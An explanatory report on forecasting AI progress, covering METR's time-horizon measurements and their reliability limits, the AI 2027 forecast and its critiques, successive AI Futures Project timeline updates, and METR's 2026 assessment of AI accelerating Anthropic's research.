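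Gary Marcus thinks a 50% success rate is too low a bar for a technology whose main weakness is unreliability. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responded to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's result in May 2026. Some commentators had said the model "broke" METR's chart. Marcus pointed out that this was true only at 50%, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. There were no measurements at 95% or 99%, so nobody knew whether those horizons would keep growing. He also warned against extending the trend indefinitely, since a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not keep doubling it at that rate until college.

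METR's main answer is that the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the two figures aren't independent. As Kwa explains, METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers for each model, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, its calculated 80% horizon can fall.

Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Marcus is therefore right that growth at high reliability has not been measured, and Kwa agrees that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. A 50% success rate is most useful where a program can check the results and discard the failures.

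*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite complaint, that a fixed threshold is unfair to AI because people fail at long tasks too. It looks for the longest tasks on which each model was still more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But Kwa says that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If so, the human success rates are too low, and the comparison makes the models look better than they are.

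### A constant rate of failure

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate success at other levels of reliability. Suppose that a long task is a chain of small steps and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them. If the risk is the same for every minute of human time, the chance of success falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

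Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is 0.32h for 80%, 0.15h for 90% and 0.0145h for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. If horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would take about four years to reach the present 50% horizon. With the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November 2026 update, it would take 22 months.

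Ord fitted this formula to METR's 2025 results for AI agents and found that it matched them about as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Human testers' results did not fit it. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant rate of failure, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes. The pattern could also come from combining the results of people with different abilities.

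The formula has done worse on newer models:

| Model | 50% horizon, minutes | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | 80% horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |

METR's curve fitting may account for part of the gap. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had made 80% horizons too short, and some of the alternative curves that Barry tried roughly double those horizons for recent models. But even doubled, Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes would be far short of the 93 minutes that Ord's formula predicts. On an eight-hour task, Ord's formula gives the model a 32% chance of success, while METR's curve gives 43%. So the model fails more often than a constant failure rate predicts on short tasks and less often on long ones.

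The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve, extended to the same level, gives about seven seconds. Both figures are calculated from curves, not measured. The 14 minutes calculated above for a 16-hour horizon is probably too high.

In 2026 Ord gave up the constant failure rate and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's curves cannot establish such a decline either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, an agent could have a constant failure rate on every task, but with a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 3 hours. Its 80% horizon would be about 40 minutes, compared with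 58 minutes if every task had a half-life of 3 hours. Nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the easier half, so the failure rate would seem to decline even though it is constant on each task.

Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, the curve is compatible with a constant, falling or rising risk within each task. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can help to distinguish these three patterns. In METR's first dataset, such runs give some evidence against a falling risk for five leading models, but only under assumptions that nobody can check with these data. The choice of formula matters less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, found that exponential decay and METR's curve gave similar rankings and horizon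 lengths.

### Getting the same task right every time

An unreliable agent may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others, or it may succeed on a given task only some of the time. METR's results are mostly of the first kind. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run. If runs were independent and succeeded with the probabilities given by METR's curve, this would happen in about 60% of cases.

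The 50% horizon is less like a coin toss than Marcus's objection suggests. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring an agent to succeed on four runs out of four made the horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average across models. If the runs were independent, the horizon would shrink much more, about 17-fold on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5. The smaller observed reduction suggests that agents tend to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. A user may therefore get much better than 50% reliability, but first has to find out which tasks the agent can handle.

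### Why the growth rate is firmer than the level

Barry's analysis gives several estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, all from the same runs:

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

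The 9-hour estimate is odd, because better results on short tasks make the horizon shorter. METR's formula predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model does fail a few, the fitted curve flattens and crosses 50% at a longer task length than it would without them. All five estimates lie within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Barry still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the method of analysis.

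Errors of this size have little effect on the long-run trend. Kwa notes that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR's times were accurate for the shortest tasks but became gradually more inflated, reaching double the true time for the longest, that would remove only one of the 13 doublings. The true doubling time would then be about 8% longer than measured. Kwa stands by a long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, but says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

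The faster growth since 2024 is less certain because it covers fewer doublings. The measured time horizon doubled 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. If the times for the longest tasks were double what they should be and those for one-hour tasks were right, the true number of doublings would be only 1.4, and the doubling time would be about 190 days instead of 113. Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

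Estimates at 80% reliability are even less settled. Moss (2026) concluded in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because the method doesn't properly allow for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. Most of Barry's alternatives make the 80% horizons longer. But if horizons double about every four months, as Moss estimates, even a tenfold error would change the date at which agents reach a given horizon by only about a year.

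That calculation assumes the growth stays exponential. Moss fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's results and found that all four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts for the coming years.

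## Turning the trend into a date

To get a date from the time-horizon trend, a forecaster needs the present horizon, the doubling time and the horizon at which AI would count as AGI. The wait is the number of doublings still needed, multiplied by the time each one takes:

months to go = doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)

In March 2025 the leading agent had a 50% horizon of about one hour. If AGI requires agents that can finish a month of skilled work, about 167 hours, that horizon must double 7.4 times. At METR's original rate of seven months per doubling, this would take 52 months, until mid-2029. At four months per doubling, close to METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2023, it would take until around August 2027.

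| Required 50% horizon | Doublings from one hour | Date at seven months per doubling | Date at four months per doubling | Doubling time needed to arrive by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | April 2028 | December 2026 | 3.9 months |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 7.4 | Mid-2029 | August 2027 | 2.8 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | Mid-2031 | Late 2028 | 1.9 months |

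In the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, the horizon would double three times at the slower rate, reaching 8 hours, and just over five times at the faster rate, reaching 38 hours. Even with the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, it would reach only 57 hours. A forecast of AGI in 2026 therefore required either faster-than-exponential growth or a low threshold. One-week software projects, which a LessWrong reader proposed as a test for automating remote work, would be a low enough threshold if a 50% success rate sufficed.

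The three inputs don't matter equally. If the present horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. A tenfold change in the required horizon moves it by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% also delays the date, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, two doublings behind its 50% horizon.

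Ajeya Cotra, one of the three forecasters in the 2023 conversation, made this kind of calculation on 14 January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours, in case the recent faster growth continued, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra, now working at METR, withdrew the forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

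Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months means doubling every 3.3 months, so Cotra's correction required growth only slightly faster than METR later measured. But she also saw a reason why growth might soon speed up.

### Why growth could be faster than exponential

Cotra's reason is that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully split the one-hour job of fixing a failing test, because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they constantly affect one another. A month-long project often goes faster when a team writes a plan and divides the work. She thinks few tasks require a year of indivisible work the way fixing a simple bug requires an hour. A mathematician's year-long work on one conjecture may be an exception.

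If all long projects could be divided in this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing the plan and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. A colleague at METR suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. The two measures nearly agree for tasks of up to about 20 hours. Beyond that they could diverge quickly, and the horizon in single-person hours would then rise sharply.

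In a related argument, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because the longer tasks require few additional skills. The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, found this doubtful even for people. An amateur with tutorials might manage a week's job, but a year's job usually needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

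A more abstract argument holds that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length seems to have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. But METR scores agents on whether they succeed, regardless of how people do, so even a superhuman agent has a finite horizon as long as its success becomes less likely on longer tasks. The *AI 2027* forecasters conceded this and did not fully endorse the argument.

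AI may also speed up the research that produces better AI, so time horizons could grow faster even if long tasks are no easier than they look. But programming is only part of that research, and faster programmers don't provide the computing power that experiments need. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated in late 2025 that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

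### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI could become superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published it with a statistical forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The group defined this as an AI that does an AI company's programming 30 times as fast and as cheaply as the company's human staff.

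The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They then added some months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortened the total time because AI would help with the research.

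On the superexponential curve the successive doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

months to go = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the sum approaches 45 months. The curve thus passes every finite horizon within 45 months.

| Required 80% horizon | Wait with constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
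|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| One work-year | 58 months | 34 months |
| Ten work-years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| One million work-years | 148 months | 44 months |

These figures exclude the extra speed-up from AI's help with research. The choice of curve matters a lot. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, which delays the superhuman coder by 28 months on the exponential curve but only eight months on the superexponential one.

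titotal's main objection was to this property. A starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years would still give a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. One Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the group's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted strong evidence for it and found none. The forecasters had also fixed the 10% reduction without allowing for any uncertainty, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

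The adjustment for AI's help with research had a different fault. Its formula set the speed of research at 1.1 times its normal level in 2025 and raised it from there. When titotal ran it backwards, the formula implied that research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution over that period was 3 to 30%.

The group preferred its second method, which starts with the date when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench and adds time estimates for the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real engineering. titotal found that the simulations used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the curve the group had fitted to RE-Bench scores.

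titotal then drew six curves, each of which someone could defend as a fit to METR's 2025 data, and endorsed none of them:

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 work-months | Reaches ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
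| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the two fastest curves. The data available in 2025 could not have excluded them.

Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication and accepted several criticisms. He dropped one argument for superexponential growth that actually counted against it, and he agreed that a graph the group had circulated did not represent the model's output. His revised model allowed for uncertainty in the 10% reduction and moved his estimate for a superhuman coder about two years later, to 2030. titotal thought most objections still applied. The objections leave superexponential growth possible, but they greatly weaken the model as evidence for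 2027 specifically.

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for about two years, but it slipped to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, as Scott Alexander, who wrote its text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. The most likely year can come well before the median when the distribution has a long tail of later dates.

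### The AI Futures Model and a simpler rival

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single simulation, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. The model uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. It then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that amount, given the growth in its chips and staff and the help it gets from AI. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a spread of dates.

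An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people in research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. At that point human researchers are no longer needed. The model then estimates when AI would equal top experts in virtually all cognitive work, which the group treats as AGI. The group says its method for translating research skill into general ability is very rough.

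The new model gave 2032 for a superhuman coder, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. The difference came mostly from a more careful treatment of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less from new evidence. Lifland adjusted for things the model left out, and his own median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2032. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

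Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the model had 33 parameters and depended far too much on the one that controls whether doublings get easier. Changing that parameter alone could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa considers time horizons too loosely defined to determine its value. His alternative model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and does not use time horizons.

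The model follows the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the human effort available for each of those rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). It doubles when AI can do half the tasks and rises a hundredfold when AI can do 99%. The efficiency of AI software, S, then grows at this rate:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing help, and β sets how much harder each further improvement becomes. Kwa's ranges put α between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only 2.5-fold.

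As effective compute (C × S) grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa thought AI could do 25 to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. With a middle value for the curve's steepness, going from 50% to 99% takes nearly a 500,000-fold increase in effective compute. At Kwa's starting rates, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together, so the increase would take about five years. The full simulation also includes slower growth in computing power after 2029 and faster research as automation spreads, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

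The assumptions are deliberately cautious because they exclude full automation and self-accelerating growth. Even so, Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people slow it on purpose. But the inputs are educated guesses, Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work, and he could not test the model against past data because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

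### How the forecasts moved in 2026

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that rate, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario expected to take a year, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

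A Second Thoughts article objected that the 65% came largely from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. The group itself estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue, a more practical measure, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

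By then the two main forecasters' medians for AGI had been slipping for about a year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives them up to January 2026:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
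| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of METR's new task suite and the results for Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

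Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, still set the required horizon at 125 years. In a comment on the update, he calculated how much each disagreement changed the model's date. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time with his own moved the date from June to October 2028. Then replacing the one-year requirement with 125 years moved it to December 2029. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, a 125-fold increase would take 31 months, but in the model it took only 14 because growth speeds up.

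In August, the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at 5 months, and the uplift level for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028.

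Extrapolations from revenue and time horizons gave Kokotajlo nearly the same answer. The agreement gave him some confidence, although he had chosen the inputs to all three estimates himself. The group also raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

A much larger revision followed on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of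 the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Continuing the growth of uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | July or December 2027 |
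| Continuing the rise in automated research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods uses time horizons as its main input. Most draw on the same evidence, either METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic and its staff, so their agreement is weaker support than five independent results would be. The AI Futures Model had also forecast poorly, since in August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had missed it. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

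Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 before the update, so one report moved it by roughly three years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

### Milestones for Anthropic's prediction

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 testable before its deadline. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he took powerful AI to mean a system that could do virtually all AI research without human help, and could also automate the remote part of research in most scientific fields and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. The forecast would fail if AI was clearly incapable of all three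 by the start of July 2027. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027* and compressed it to about 60% of its length, because real progress was behind the scenario and the target date was earlier. The resulting milestones concern tasks inside an AI company. He expected agents to do worse on a company's real engineering tasks than on METR's, so he halved METR's 50% horizons to compare them with the milestones. An agent would therefore need a 16-hour METR horizon to finish one-day tasks at the company half the time.

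| Date | Milestone | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; agents usually finish one-day tasks | Reached, probably a few months late |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; agents usually finish two-week tasks | Missed on most estimates |
| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast; agents usually finish tasks of many months | Missed for ordinary tasks; speed disputed |
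| October or November 2026 | Agents usually finish huge new software projects that are easy to check | Largely reached, ahead of schedule |
| December 2026 | Full or nearly full automation of research engineering | Not reached |

For March, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon converts to six hours of company work, slightly less than a working day. The horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its page in May, converts to eight hours or more. Estimates of the speedup vary widely. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, which would satisfy even the June milestone. But people often overestimate such gains. In August Kokotajlo put the figure at 2, and Greenblatt privately estimated AI's boost to research labour as a whole at 1.7.

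The two-week tasks in the June milestone correspond to a METR horizon of 160 hours. METR's suite could not measure a horizon that long, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to only about 26 hours by June.

The September milestone is harder to judge. If AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November, Greenblatt's conversion implies that engineers were working about ten times as fast, twice what the milestone required. That is hard to reconcile with the August estimates, which put engineers' speed-up at about 2 times. Either the gains grew very quickly in the autumn, or AI was helping with much more than engineering, or METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high.

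Agents did best on tasks where a program can check the result. Greenblatt had suggested, as an example of the October or November milestone, rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch in another language, with similar performance. Agents had already written a less demanding compiler by February. During 2026 he concluded in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that agents could often complete such projects. He expected their 50% horizon on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check to reach years or even decades by the end of the year.

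Greenblatt had expected progress three to four times slower than this schedule. He thought December 2026 would look like the schedule's March, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and agents finishing tasks of nearly a day. He had calculated that METR's trend would reach 16 hours at the end of the year, but Mythos Preview reached that by May. Progress was therefore faster than he had forecast but slower than Anthropic's date seemed to require. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

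Greenblatt also gives reasons why automated engineering might not lead straight to powerful AI. METR compares agents with good engineers, while full automation requires matching the best ones on the hardest problems. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. People can also remain necessary long after agents can do nearly everything else, because of a few persistent weaknesses. Greenblatt thought getting from automated engineering to powerful AI could take one to four years, or much less if automated research soon followed.

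## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The forecasters who brought their dates forward in November 2026 did so because METR found that AI was already making research at Anthropic much faster. This matters for timelines because better models can do more of the research that produces the next models, which can then do still more of it. Full recursive self-improvement would mean AI designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point. A weaker form of the loop is also possible, with people directing the work and AI doing much of it. Revenue helps drive the loop too, because more useful models bring in more money for computing power, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

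If research doubles its pace and stays there, a milestone that was four years away arrives in two. It arrives sooner than that only if each new model raises the pace again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

The parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up also limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

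Here p is the share of time spent on work AI helps with, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher works only about 1.5 times as fast overall. Even if coding became instant, the overall speedup would be only about 1.7 times. Anthropic has already run into this limit. As agents wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

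### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, past data on the efficiency of its training methods, and figures for compute, staff and code. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

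The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR's overall estimate is a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

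Some of the evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training ended between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. One good idea could cause a single jump, but a feedback loop should make successive models improve faster than the old trend, as the unreleased ones appear to do.

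Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure assumes a total speed-up of 2 and uses METR's estimate, which METR considers very uncertain, that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.7). METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI alone would make progress 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate used for the new dates.

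METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. In its summary, METR warns that it may have given too little weight to non-AI factors, to the index's focus on verifiable tasks, and to reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 30% higher than Anthropic's in those years, the current rate would be only about 1.5 times normal. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

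Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks, including computing power, changed several times during the assessment.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing material. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full evidence, METR's team disagreed about what it meant.

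Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and might show other developers how to go faster.

There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. It also contradicted Anthropic. In August the company had reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026).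 METR read both the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

### Why employees' estimates are higher

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

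METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, when it reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

A more careful poll in March covered 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the gain at about 1.55 times for research labour as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering.

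As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

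Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that eight times as much code still implies that researchers more than doubled their output, assuming that a line of code is as good and concise as it was before 2025. To see why the gain is much smaller than eightfold, suppose that researchers keep spending a fixed share a of their time on coding, and that their output is code^a × other work^(1 − a). Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula lets them use more code in each project once code takes less time to write. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^a, which is 2 if coding takes a third of their time and 2.8 if it takes half.

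The result depends on the quality of the code. If half the new lines were padding, useful code would have increased only fourfold. Output would then have risen 1.6-fold, assuming a third of the time is spent on coding. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

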